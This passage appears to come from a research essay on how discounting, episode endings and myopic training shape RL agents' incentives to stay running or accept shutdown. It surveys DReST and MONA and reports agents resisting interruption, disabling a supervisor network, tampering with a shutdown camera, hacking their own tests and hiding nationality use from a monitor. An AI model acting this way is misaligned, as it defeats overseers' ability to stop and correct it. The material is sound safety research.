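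Langosco and colleagues found direct evidence that a policy need not pursue the states its critic values most. In the CoinRun experiment described earlier, their critic gave its highest values to positions next to the wall at the end of a level, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. They then made the wall permeable. A policy that pursued those positions would have stopped at the wall or come back to it, but in all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept moving right. Although the critic had helped train the policy, the two had learned different substitutes for the coin. A critic's high value for staying active would be similarly weak evidence about what its policy will do in an unfamiliar situation.

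The argument is weaker for agents that use value estimates to choose actions. Turner limits his claim to algorithms that adjust a policy directly, without planning. *Human preferences as RL critic values* argues that a critic may largely govern human behaviour, and would do so in an AI built like a brain. In that case, a high value estimate for continuing to run would nearly be a preference. It would also be easier to find and edit than a disposition spread through a policy.

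Even then, the preference may not last. Byrnes, in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, compares learning to a demon that edits an agent's desires until they match the reward signal. If the agent desires something at 10 points and it delivers −5, the demon lowers the desire. An agent that kept learning after running stopped producing reward would lose its preference for running, much as the outdated sorter described earlier eventually corrects its stored value. A deployed model whose weights no longer change cannot lose the preference in this way.

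The mixing results don't bear on this dispute because they concern the reward function, not a policy's motives. An agent that stays on because a faulty reward function gives it 0.99 per idle step is doing what its training rewarded. It might stop readily if someone corrected the function and trained it further. To an operator, it looks the same as an agent that has learned to prefer continuing, but it needs better rewards, while the other agent needs a change in what it has learned from its rewards.

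A policy learns to stay active for the sake of reward, rather than simply to stay active, from cases where staying active does not earn the most reward. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels made their CoinRun agent much more likely to go for the coin. The equivalent for staying active would be to include a small share of training episodes in which stopping earns more than continuing.

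## Experiments that change how episodes end

An experimenter can make stopping more or less attractive without changing the task, by changing what the training software counts as an ending and how much an ending is worth. Some researchers have done this while looking for faults in robot training, and others because they wanted agents that accept shutdown. Most of them kept the discount factor fixed, so their experiments mainly measure how much of an agent's tendency to keep running comes from how endings are treated.

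### Imitators that avoid the end

In adversarial imitation learning, the agent has recordings of an expert but no reward for the task itself. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the expert's moves from the agent's, and the agent receives reward for moves that look like the expert's. There are three common ways to compute this reward from D, the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a move came from the expert.

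| Reward for a move | Sign | Effect when ending is worth zero |
|---|---|---|
| −log(1−D) | Never negative | Favours staying |
| log D | Never positive | Favours leaving |
| log D − log(1−D) | Either | Depends on how well the agent imitates |

Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, pointed out that the usual software assigns zero reward by default after an episode ends. With the first formula, this gives the agent a survival bias, however badly it imitates.

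In the paper's example, the expert goes from a start state to a middle state and then to a goal. An imitator can instead step back from the middle to the start and repeat the first move. The step back earns almost nothing, because the expert never took it, but the first move earns its reward a second time. At γ = 0.99, this detour lowers the return only if the first move earns less than about 2% of what the last move earns. Against an agent that takes the detour once, the best possible discriminator gives the first move about 63% as much reward as the last. With those rewards, the expert's route has the higher return only if γ is below about 0.73, an effective horizon of less than four steps.

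Kostrikov and colleagues also trained Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot, with an untrained discriminator. It gave 0.5 for every move, so Hopper earned the same positive reward at each step until it fell. With no demonstrations to learn from, the robot still scored around 1,000, which was about a third of the expert's score and better than an agent trained to copy the expert's recorded actions directly. Hopper's own survival bonus is worth 1,000 over a full 1,000-step episode, so we would expect roughly this score from a robot that had learned to stay upright and little else.

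Their remedy was to let the discriminator learn a reward for having ended, by comparing the expert's endings with the agent's. They added an input that marks the ended state, which the software treats as lasting forever. If the learned reward for that state is e per step, ending is worth

γe/(1−γ)

on top of the reward for the last move. At γ = 0.99, a learned reward of 0.5 makes ending worth 49.5. For an agent that would otherwise earn r per step by running, the gap is now γ(r − e)/(1−γ). A longer horizon still magnifies this gap, but the expert's behaviour now helps to determine whether it favours running or stopping. Kostrikov and colleagues tried adding the whole sum at the last step, but training was much more stable when the critic learned it gradually.

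They tested the remedy on a simulated robot arm that had to reach for a block or push one block next to another, using 600 demonstrations that people had recorded in virtual reality. With the never-negative reward and endings worth zero, the arm failed completely. With a learned reward for ending, it soon imitated the demonstrators. The third formula, which can take either sign, had the opposite problem, and agents often learned to end the episode early. This happened because the discriminator easily recognises the agent's moves early in training, which makes most rewards negative.

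### The same algorithm with opposite biases

*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) uses two tiny tasks to isolate this fault. In both, the agent can move back and forth between two states for ten steps, or leave early through a third state that ends the episode. Every reward is +1 in EarlyTerm+, so the agent should stay, and −1 in EarlyTerm−, so it should leave. An algorithm that favours staying regardless of the demonstrations will pass EarlyTerm+ and fail EarlyTerm−.

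The experiment tested three published implementations of generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), the best-known algorithm of this kind, using demonstrations from an optimal expert. Each implementation had 15 runs of 500,000 steps on each task. Two of them matched the expert on EarlyTerm+, which rewards survival, but did worse than random movement on EarlyTerm−. The third did the reverse. An engineer who tested the first two only on tasks that reward survival would have concluded that they imitate well.

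Freire and colleagues also tested an algorithm that learns its reward from comparisons of short clips. Its results ranged from expert level to about random. All the clips had the same length and every step had the same reward, so the agent kept the random reward function it started with. This is the unknown constant that Knox and colleagues warned about, and it determined whether the agent stayed or left.

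### Rewards that can penalise delay

Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, calculated when an imitator gets more reward by not finishing. Suppose that the agent is one move from the goal and that a perfect discriminator gives a reward of 1 for the expert's move. The agent can finish and collect a final reward of 1, or it can make a wrong move, correct it, and repeat the two moves forever.

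If wrong moves earn 0, looping is worth γ/(1−γ²), which is more than 1 whenever γ is above 0.618. This threshold corresponds to an effective horizon of only 2.6 steps and does not depend on the length of the expert's route. With a "neutral" reward, which can be positive or negative, a wrong move earns −1. Looping is then worth −1/(1+γ), so finishing is better at every discount factor.

| Discount factor γ | Finishing | Looping, wrong moves earn 0 | Looping, wrong moves earn −1 |
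|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 | −0.67 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 4.7 | −0.53 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 49.7 | −0.50 |
| 0.999 | 1 | 499.7 | −0.50 |

The horizon has a large effect on the results in the third column and almost none on those in the fourth. To make the agent finish, a designer could shorten its horizon to two steps, which would make it unsuitable for most tasks, or keep the long horizon and change the reward for wrong moves. The second option depends on every loop containing a move that the expert would not make.

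Jena and colleagues tested five small grid tasks, using 1,000 demonstrations for each. In the first two, the episode ends only when the agent reaches the goal. In the other three, the episode also ends in failure if the agent opens the wrong door (GoToDoor), opens the blue door before the red one (RedBlueDoors), or steps into lava (DistShift). The table gives the share of test episodes in which agents completed the task, over three training runs.

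| Reward scheme | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never negative | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Never positive | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| Never positive, discriminator untrained | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |
| Learned reward for ending | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| Neutral | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

With the never-negative reward, episodes ran until the time limit in every task. The never-positive reward did well in tasks where agents could end the episode early only by succeeding. In the Empty grid, agents reached the goal every time even with an untrained discriminator, because a constant penalty was enough to drive them there. In tasks with several ways to end the episode, the penalty sometimes led agents to choose a wrong one.

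The scheme from Kostrikov and colleagues scored worst among the trained alternatives to the never-negative reward in all three tasks with wrong endings. Jena and colleagues attribute this to its use of a single state for all endings. If the expert's episodes all end, the discriminator learns to reward having ended, and it gives the same reward to an agent that ends in lava as to one that reaches the goal. Jena and colleagues had rewritten the scheme to use a different learning algorithm, so the scores do not measure the original program. The weakness would still matter for shutdown, because an agent with one learned value for all endings could not distinguish finishing its job from being switched off halfway.

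### When the clock runs out

Software that treats a timeout as a real ending also lowers the learned value of running. With a limit of 100 steps, the parcel machine's value at the start of a run is at most 63 when γ is 0.99 and 95 when γ is 0.999. The correction that Pardo and colleagues recommend restores these values to 100 and 1,000. How software treats a timeout can therefore affect the learned value of running as much as a large change in the discount factor.

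Pardo and colleagues showed how this affects behaviour in a small grid with one goal worth 50 points and another worth 20. Each move lost the agent 1 point, and a run lasted at most three steps. An agent that could see the time remaining went to the nearest goal if it could get there in time and otherwise stayed where it was. A second agent, which could not see the time remaining and treated timeouts as real endings, always set off for the nearest goal, even when it was too far away to reach. A third, which added the estimated future value at each timeout, learned to head for the goal worth 50 from any distance, although no training run lasted more than three steps.

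With the same correction, the Hopper robot trained in episodes of only 200 steps but could then hop for at least a million, about two hours of simulated time. In another task, a ball had to push a cube to a series of targets. Agents trained with the correction in runs of 50 steps reached far more targets in tests of 1,000 steps than agents trained without it.

If an episode really ends at a deadline and the agent can observe how much time is left, the value of staying active disappears as the deadline approaches. Pardo and colleagues gave Hopper a real limit of 300 steps and included the remaining time in the agent's input. The agent hopped normally for most of the run, then threw itself forward at the end, gaining some distance but falling. It had learned to stay upright only as long as doing so earned a bonus, at least where its training had included the deadline.

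A real ending can also spare the agent the later penalties of an action. In another of their tasks, the agent can wait and receive nothing, or jump once for a reward of 1, after which it loses 1 at every step and cannot escape. An agent that sees how much time remains waits until the last step to jump, but one that cannot see this does best never to jump.

*Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues, 2021) measured the effect of the timeout correction on a larger problem. Thousands of simulated four-legged robots trained at once, in episodes of up to 20 seconds. At 50 decisions a second and γ = 0.99, the effective horizon was two seconds, a tenth of a full-length episode. The critic had no information about the time remaining, so it could not predict timeouts. Adding the estimated future value at timeouts reduced the critic's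 errors and raised total reward by about 10% to 20% on both flat and rough ground. Falls still counted as real endings because the critic could predict them.

We can estimate the original error for a robot that never falls and earns a constant reward. One update in every 1,000 would assign zero value to the future. The estimated value would then settle at 91% of its correct level, according to the formula for a machine that may break down. The gain in reward is a separate quantity that depends on how a better critic improves the policy, but the calculation shows that the correction matters even when episodes are ten times longer than the horizon.

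### What an operator's stop looks like to the learner

Engineers introduced the timeout correction to make robots walk better, but it also applies to shutdown. Suppose an operator stops the parcel machine during training and the software records a timeout. Once the machine has learned the value of running, its learning target is the same as if it had kept running, so pressing a button to cancel the stop has an advantage of zero at every discount factor. Recording the stop as a timeout therefore removes the incentive to cancel it, while a shorter horizon would only reduce that incentive.

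Some standard algorithms do something similar automatically. In Q-learning, the target is computed as if the agent will take its best action next, even if an operator is about to make it do something else. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2017 experiment in which Leike and colleagues trained two agents in a small grid designed to test their response to interruption. The agent trained with Rainbow, a form of Q-learning, allowed shutdown, while the one trained with A2C, which adjusts a policy using the rewards it actually collects, learned to resist. This result agrees with the theory, but the algorithms differ in many other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of how they handle interruption.

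A machine trained as though stops never happen has no reason to prepare for one. It would not, for example, put down a fragile object before an expected shutdown. Thornley and colleagues raise a similar objection to utility indifference, a proposal to adjust an agent's goals so that shutting down is always worth the same as continuing. Such an agent acts as if shutdown were impossible, so it has no incentive to preserve its ability to shut down safely.

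### The same robot at two discount factors

Pardo and colleagues also trained agents on several simulated robots at both γ = 0.99 and γ = 1, with ten runs for each task. The task, rewards and algorithm stayed the same, so this is close to the comparison we want. Agents whose input did not include the time often became unstable at γ = 1. The Hopper agent described at the start, which stayed in place to collect its survival bonus, was one of these.

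The longer horizon alone doesn't seem to explain why the robot stayed in place, because the agent that could observe the time still jumped forward and fell at the end of its run when γ was 1. The robot that stayed in place had a long horizon but couldn't tell when its rewards would stop. Without discounting, timeouts also made its training data much more contradictory, since two situations that looked identical could be followed by hundreds of rewards or by none. Staying in place may have been a poor policy that an unstable learner got stuck in.

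The experiment measured total reward and recorded the robots' final poses. It did not offer a reward for stopping, so we cannot tell how much reward either agent would have given up to keep going. A smaller γ might also have had an effect that comparing 0.99 with 1 would miss, because both horizons are long compared with the time Hopper takes to fall.

### A learner that can remove its supervisor

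*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) describes an experiment in which the learner can influence the stops. Geoffrey Hinton suggested that AI should care for people as a mother cares for her child. Balogh reverses the roles during training, so that a "mother" network supervises a "child" network and judges whether the child's actions would harm anyone.

The learner earns a reward r for each step it spends on its own task. Whenever nobody is waiting, someone asks for water at the next step with probability p. The learner then has two steps to bring it, and earns R for doing so. If it proposes a harmful action, such as letting the request lapse, the supervisor ends its run and it earns nothing more. The learner can also spend one step disabling the supervisor and then work on its own task forever, which is worth γr/(1−γ).

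The critical moment comes when a request has one step left. Serving it and disabling the supervisor both use up the current step. Serving earns R now. Disabling earns nothing now but frees the learner from all future service, and each of those services would replace a step worth r with one worth R. Let N be the number of future services, discounted for delay. The two options are equal when

R = N(r − R)

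Balogh's equations give N = γ³p / [(1−γ)(1 + γp + γ²p)]. Substituting this and rearranging gives the threshold

R/r = γ³p/(1 − γ + γp)

Below this ratio, the learner does better by disabling the supervisor. At Balogh's settings, γ = 0.95 and p = 0.5, the threshold is 0.8165, so bringing water must earn at least about 82% as much as a step of the learner's own work. The next table applies the formula to other discount factors.

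| Discount factor γ | Future services, discounted (N) | Lowest R/r that protects the supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| 0.9 | 2.0 | 0.66 |
| 0.95 | 4.5 | 0.82 |
| 0.99 | 24.4 | 0.96 |
| 0.999 | 249 | 0.996 |

A longer horizon raises the reward for service needed to keep the learner from removing the supervisor, but this reward never exceeds r, because a learner that earned as much from service as from its own work would gain nothing by removing the supervisor. As γ rises from 0.9 to 0.999, the value of working undisturbed grows from 9r to 999r, while the required reward grows by only half. Adjusting the reward for service, where the designer can do so, is therefore a more practical remedy than shortening the horizon.

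In the simulation, Balogh set r to 6, and service earns 3, so the ratio is 0.5, well below the threshold. When the supervisor responded to mistakes by ending the episode, all five training runs produced learners that frequently disabled it. Balogh also tried a supervisor that replaced the harmful action with the right one and let the episode continue. The probability that learners disabled this supervisor was zero to two decimal places. The discount factor was 0.95 throughout, so the difference came from how the supervisor responded to mistakes.

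With the gentler supervisor, however, the learner never learned to bring water, because the supervisor did it instead. When mistakes ended the run, the learner picked up the right behaviour after the equivalent of one to two and a half mistakes. The threat of ending the run therefore worked well for training, but it also gave the learner a reason to disable the supervisor. Avoiding harm to people did not prevent this, because disabling the supervisor does not count as harm by the measure Balogh's learners use.

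According to the formula, a learner with the same rewards should leave its supervisor alone once γ falls below about 0.835, an effective horizon of six steps, but the simulation did not test this. It also calculated each learning step from a complete model of the world, so the learners never had to cope with noisy or missing experience. A learner relying on trial and error might take much longer to discover the benefit of disabling its supervisor.

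### Training an agent to be neutral about length

A simple way to limit what an agent gains by staying active is to have its goals expire at a set time. Thornley and colleagues doubt that designers could find a duration long enough for useful work and short enough for safety. They propose instead to train agents to prefer doing better in a run of a given length but to have no preference between runs of different lengths. They define a preference as reliably choosing one option over another, and a lack of preference as picking at random.

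Their training method is called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. The agent repeats the same small task many times, and its reward shrinks if it keeps choosing the same length of run. In a grid with coins to collect, the reward for a coin is

λ^(n − (i−1)/k) × c/m

Here c is the value of the coin, and m is the largest discounted total that any policy could collect in a run of the chosen length. The agent is on its i-th run, has chosen this length n times before, and has k lengths to choose from. The constant λ is between 0 and 1, and the experiments used 0.9.

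Suppose there are two lengths and the agent has chosen the long one ten times in a row. On the eleventh run, the multiplier is 0.9⁵, or 0.59, for another long run and 0.9⁻⁵, or 1.69, for a short one. Every run looks the same to the agent, so it can't alternate between the lengths as it would if it could count its runs. The best it can do is choose each length half the time. Thornley and colleagues prove that any policy with the highest expected reward chooses evenly between the lengths and collects as much as possible within each.

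The method uses two discount factors, λ for repetition and γ for delay within a run. For the parcel machine at γ = 0.99, a run of ten parcels is worth 9.6 and a run of 100 is worth 63.4. At γ = 0.9, they are worth 6.5 and 10.0. The method divides each value by its own maximum, m, which gives 1 in all four cases, so lengthening the horizon by raising γ does not make the longer run more attractive.

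Within a run, γ still determines how much speed matters. At γ = 0.99, the first of ten parcels contributes 10.5% of the total and the last contributes 9.6%. At γ = 0.5, the first contributes about half and the last about 0.1%. A designer can therefore use γ to make the agent work faster without giving it an incentive to lengthen or shorten the run.

The main experiment used a grid in which runs last four steps unless the agent presses a button that adds four more. The agent can reach the most valuable coin only in the longer run. Thornley and colleagues trained ten agents with DReST and ten with the ordinary reward, each for 131,072 runs at γ = 0.95. They measured neutrality by the entropy of the agent's choice of length, which is 1 if the agent is equally likely to choose either length and 0 if it always chooses the same one. They measured usefulness by the share of the available discounted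 coins that the agent collects, given the length it chose.

| Training reward | Neutrality | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.199 | 0.936 |
| DReST | 0.995 | 0.900 |

The ordinary agents pressed the delay button almost every time, while the DReST agents pressed it about half the time. The DReST agents learned to collect coins about as quickly as the ordinary agents, so neutrality barely slowed learning in this grid.

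Calculating m is easy in a small grid but could be hard for an agent working in the real world. To see how much m matters, Thornley and colleagues left it out and varied the value of one coin from 0.01 to 100 while keeping the other at 1. They set γ to 1 so that the delay to each coin had no effect. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 as long as the coins' values differed by no more than a factor of ten. A neutrality of 0.5 means the agent chooses one length about 89% of the time.

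Without m, the horizon would matter again. The parcel machine's run of 100 parcels is worth 1.5 times its run of ten at γ = 0.9, and 9.6 times at γ = 0.999. If the longer run had 1,000 parcels, the ratio would still be 1.5 at γ = 0.9 but would rise to 64 at γ = 0.999, far outside the range where the coin agents stayed fairly neutral. A shorter horizon would therefore help a designer who could estimate m only roughly. Lowering λ would also help, because it strengthens the penalty for repetition.

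### From random choices to accepting shutdown

Thornley and colleagues argue that an agent that chooses to delay its shutdown half the time can still be safe, because an agent in the real world rarely chooses the length of its run outright. It chooses between actions that make a longer or shorter run more likely, and resisting shutdown normally takes effort that it could spend on its task. They argue that an agent with no preference between lengths would not give anything up to change the odds. Doing so would be like agreeing to settle a question by tossing a coin and then paying to have the coin weighted. An agent with no such preference would give up no reward to avert a stop, whatever its discount factor, whereas the ordinary parcel machine would give up as much as γr/(1−γ).

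The paper calls this argument somewhat speculative and does not test it. In its experiment, the agents stored a separate policy for each situation in a table, with no neural network, and the delay button always worked. Planned follow-up experiments would train agents to be neutral in predictable grids and then test them in grids where the button works only some of the time.

The argument also assumes that resisting shutdown makes the agent do worse at its task in some cases and never makes it do better. The parcel machine that could cancel a shutdown while sorting, without losing any reward, does not meet this condition. If such a machine were neutral about episode length, its preferences would not stop it from sometimes pressing the button.

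Thorstad points out that a shutdown request is evidence of possible harm, which raises another difficulty. A machine that took the harm into account would prefer the shorter run, but strict neutrality rules out any preference between run lengths. Thornley and colleagues deliberately exclude a preference for shorter runs because an agent that had one might misbehave to get itself switched off. A neutral machine would therefore depend on its operator to notice the harm and stop it.

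## Experiments with fully short-sighted training

DReST changes the reward an agent gets for running longer without changing its horizon. A more drastic approach is fully short-sighted training, with γ set to 0. In theory, a parcel machine trained this way would give up nothing to prevent a stop after the current parcel. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether learners trained this way ignore the future in practice, and found that some do not.

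Krueger and colleagues were concerned with systems such as news recommenders. A recommender can improve its accuracy by getting better at predicting what its users will click, or by changing who its users are and what they like so that their clicks become easier to predict. The second method improves accuracy only later, so a learner that counts only the present should not use it. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden when the learner behaves as if it did not exist. They suspected that changing the training method could make the learner act on a hidden incentive even if the reward stayed the same.

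### A test in which cooperation pays later

One very simple test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own past. At each step the agent either cooperates or defects. Its reward depends on that choice and on its previous one, which it cannot observe.

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

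Whatever the agent did before, cooperating lowers its current reward by 0.5 and raises its next reward by 1. Cooperating is therefore better when γ is above 0.5. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per step, and one that always defects averages −0.5. An agent with γ = 0 should still always defect, and defecting passes the test because it shows that the agent ignores future rewards.

The basic learner used REINFORCE, a simple algorithm that makes an action more likely when a high reward follows it. Its policy was a single number that set the probability of defecting. With γ = 0, it almost always passed.

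The results changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training (PBT), a method for tuning learning algorithms. PBT trains many learners side by side. Every T steps, it replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best fifth, then makes small random changes to settings such as the learning rate. Although every learner still had γ = 0, large populations often ended up cooperating, especially when a small T made selection frequent.

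One cause is that selection depends on behavior over more than one step. PBT ranked the learners by their reward on the last step of each interval. When an interval lasts several steps, a steady cooperator receives 0 on the last step and a steady defector receives −0.5, so PBT copies the cooperator. The delayed benefit of cooperating therefore affects which learners survive, even though it is never used in a learner's own updates.

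Cooperation also persisted when T was 1, so it must have had a second cause. A single reward still depends on the previous action, and a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated a step ago. Suppose five learners all cooperate and each receives 0. If one switches to defecting, it receives 0.5 and PBT copies it. On the next step it receives −0.5, less than the 0 that the remaining cooperators receive, and PBT may then replace it.

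Krueger and colleagues tested the two causes separately. First they replaced PBT with an outer loop that adjusted the policy to increase total reward over the last T steps. This learner cooperated only when T was greater than 1, as we would expect if the longer horizon caused the cooperation.

The experiment on the second cause used Q-learning with γ = 0 and no outer loop, and the agent chose its action at random 10% of the time. In three of the first five runs, it kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. Judging from the reward table, this probably happened because the agent could not observe its previous action, so it had only one average for cooperating and one for defecting. After a spell of cooperation, defecting earns 0.5 once and then −0.5 on every further step, which lowers the average for defecting until cooperating looks better again. In these failed runs, both averages hovered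 around −0.07.

This failure occurred in ten of 30 runs, and only when Krueger and colleagues started the agent in the cooperative state with one invented memory of a loss from defecting. Without that start, the agent always learned to defect. Once established, cooperation could last at least 50,000 steps. An agent that could observe its previous action would learn a separate estimate for each row of the table and find defecting better by 0.5 in both. The Q-learner's estimates mixed the effect of its present action with evidence about its past actions, which is different from valuing the future.

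Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping as a remedy, which moves the learners between copies of the environment at every step. A learner that cooperates still loses 0.5, but the next learner to arrive collects the benefit of 1. Because cooperation then helps a rival, selection is less likely to favour it. A learner's own habits also no longer predict the state it encounters. With swapping, cooperation fell to nearly the level of the basic learner, although it still reached 20% with ten learners and T = 1. All 30 Q-learning runs passed.

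Swapping did not work in a more elaborate simulation of a news recommender, with ten types of user and ten types of article. Each recommendation increased the user's interest in that topic, and how often users came back depended on how much the top article interested them. With PBT, the recommender became accurate sooner, but the users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster. Krueger and colleagues believe swapping suits this task badly because the copies of the audience become different over time, so the best recommendation differs from copy to copy.

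These tests concern future reward in general and don't include an off switch, but the same kind of selection could favour machines that avoid being stopped. Suppose a developer trains many parcel machines at γ = 0 and every 100 steps copies those with the highest latest reward. A machine that an operator has switched off receives 0, while one that happened to block the operator still receives 1. Copying would then spread the blocking behaviour through the population, even though no update within any machine had reinforced it for its later benefit.

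### Adding an overseer's foresight

Even where γ = 0 works as intended, it can make an agent useless. A machine that must fetch a parcel before sorting it earns nothing for fetching. A team at Google DeepMind proposed a solution called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, train an agent one step at a time but add to its reward an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The overseer can be a person or another model. This judgement takes the place of the discounted sum of later rewards, so for an action a in a state s the agent maximises

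reward(s, a) + approval(s, a)

In a blog post also titled *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah distinguish between foresight from optimisation and foresight from the reward. An ordinary agent can discover by trial and error that a strange first move leads to a high reward fifty steps later. A MONA agent gets credit for that move only if the overseer expects it to help. The overseer may hold a forecasting exercise or ask the agent to explain itself, but the approval must not depend on what happens afterwards.

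The method targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through a plan that needs at least two steps and that its designers would not want. It does not address undesired single actions that earn a high reward immediately. Farquhar and colleagues think those are easier to detect and usually less dangerous.

The MONA paper also proves a theorem about the agent's incentives, using a diagram with arrows from each quantity to the quantities it influences. An agent has an incentive to control a quantity if a path of arrows leads from its action, through that quantity, to something it is trained to maximise. For an ordinary agent, such paths pass through every later state and reward in the episode, but for a MONA agent they pass only through the next state, the immediate reward and the approval. A parcel machine trained this way has no incentive to control whether it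 is running ten steps from now, though it does have an incentive to influence the approval, for instance by making an action look better to the overseer than it is.

The theorem covers the agent's training objective, but selecting between agents can add another. A developer who trained several MONA agents and kept the one with the best long-run results would add an outer loop by hand, much like the one that made Krueger and colleagues' learners cooperate.

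### Three case studies

In each case study, Farquhar and colleagues trained agents with ordinary reinforcement learning and with MONA, using the same rewards for both. The two methods differed in how far back a reward could reinforce earlier actions, so these experiments come close to a controlled comparison of a long horizon with a horizon of one step.

In the first experiment, the agent was the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash, which wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. A second copy of the model rated the tests for correctness but not for thoroughness. The reward for the code depended mainly on the share of the agent's own tests that it passed. Each method had ten runs, with 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation. With ordinary training, the agent wrote tests that were too easy and code that passed them without solving the problem. Its measured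 reward was high, but its code did badly on better tests that it had not written. With MONA, the agent earned a lower measured reward but wrote better code.

Gemini already wrote good code, so Farquhar and colleagues prompted it to act as a bad programmer, which left room for training to improve it. They caution that the prompt probably affected what Gemini explored.

In the second case study, the same model summarised an artificial loan application, then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. The applicant's nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while their income and expenses predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary.

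Over five runs, the ordinarily trained agent scored above 0.4 and hardly ever triggered the monitor. Its performance fell sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, which showed that information about nationality was still reaching the decision. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and the same change did not affect its performance. The researchers also had a frozen model make the decision from the trained agent's summaries. The comparison suggested that the ordinary agent first exploited how any copy of the model would read a summary, and later learned a better strategy that relied on coordination between its own two steps.

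The third case study is closest to a shutdown problem, because a device can end the agent's run. On a 4×4 grid, the agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box entering the hole. The designers want the agent to push in one box, but if it interferes with the camera, the episode continues and it can push in a second. Episodes last at most 50 steps, so step penalties total at most 0.5, and pushing in the second box always increases the agent's total reward. Because each step reduces reward, the agent benefits from a longer episode only by pushing in the second box.

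The grid is small enough to calculate the best policy for any number of steps ahead, so Farquhar and colleagues could vary the horizon from 1 to 50. Unlike a discount factor, this horizon completely excludes rewards beyond a fixed number of steps. They based the approval on the value function of a policy that pushes in one box as intended. With accurate approval, the one-step agent behaved as intended, and interference with the camera became more common as the horizon grew. When they added noise to the approval, agents with very short horizons failed at the task more often. An intermediate horizon could then be long enough to make up for the noise but too short for the undesired plan. The range of safe horizons widened when interfering with the camera took more steps.

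But a longer horizon does not always earn more reward. Farquhar and colleagues give an example in which an agent that looks one step ahead happens to choose a path worth 91 in total, while one that looks two steps ahead chooses a path worth −91. For the same reason, they could not prove that a short horizon rules out every long undesired plan. An agent could carry one out by accident if each step happened to look good at the time.

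Repeating the grid experiment with a neural network trained by PPO produced the same contrast. In another experiment, MONA training started from a policy that always interfered with the camera and replaced that behaviour with the intended one, so MONA did more than keep the agent from discovering the plan.

Another experiment, in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, was inconclusive. Farquhar and colleagues expected ordinary training to make the agents collude across auctions and MONA to prevent it. The agents tried several forms of collusion under ordinary training, but settled into competing under both methods.

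### Where the approval comes from

MONA's safety depends on how the overseer determines approval. In one version of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues gave the agent's summary to a frozen model, let that model make the decision, and used the resulting reward as the approval. The agent still trained one step at a time, but the approval now depended on the outcome. The agent learned to slant its summaries in ways that swayed the frozen model, and its decisions again depended on nationality.

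The MONA paper describes several ways to construct approval. In the safest, the overseer predicts how much an action would help if the overseer had to finish the task. In a less restrictive version, the overseer predicts how much the action would help if the agent carried on, without watching what the agent does next. In the least restrictive, the overseer lets the agent finish the task in the real world and bases the approval on what happened, which makes MONA equivalent to ordinary training.

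Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, began testing this range on the camera grid. Heath used DeepMind's released results for ordinary training and for MONA with exact approval, rather than repeating the full training. The new runs replaced exact approval with simple classifiers trained to predict whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour or to interference with the camera.

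| Training | Interfered with the camera | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, best learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The zero in the last row is weak evidence of safety. These runs lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most settings had only one run. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to carry out the undesired plan. Longer training might make the agent more useful or bring the interference back.

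### The dispute over short-sighted agents

Supporters of myopic training argue that it removes an agent's reason to stay active. Staying active helps with almost any long-term aim, but an agent that cares only about the current step has no later steps to stay active for. Supporters also argue that errors in an overseer's approval do less damage than errors in reward. An error in a reward given at every step adds up over a long horizon, but if an overseer rates one action 0.05 too highly, an agent with γ = 0 overvalues that action by only 0.05.

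The drawback of this protection is that the overseer has to foresee which actions will be useful, whereas an ordinary agent can learn that from results. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 with the help of a move that top players at first thought was a blunder. MONA would be unlikely to teach such a move. Farquhar and colleagues do prove that if the approval comes from an expert's value function, the trained agent will do at least as well as the expert. But they did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they thought developers could still detect and correct those systems' mistakes.

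Training an agent at γ = 0 also does not guarantee that it will reason short-sightedly. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes a button that earns an agent 1 in the current episode and loses it 10 in the next. A short-sighted agent should press it. But suppose the agent reasons that its predecessors think as it does. If it presses, they probably pressed too and it has already lost 10, whereas if it refrains, they probably refrained. Refraining then looks better by 9, so the agent protects its successors from the loss even though it does not care about them. The Q-learner in the prisoner's dilemma fell into a similar pattern without any reasoning.

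Uncertainty about time can have the same effect. Suppose pressing the button lowers reward by 10 for every agent after step 1,000. An agent that doesn't know which step it is on should not press it if it thinks there is more than a 10% chance it is past step 1,000.

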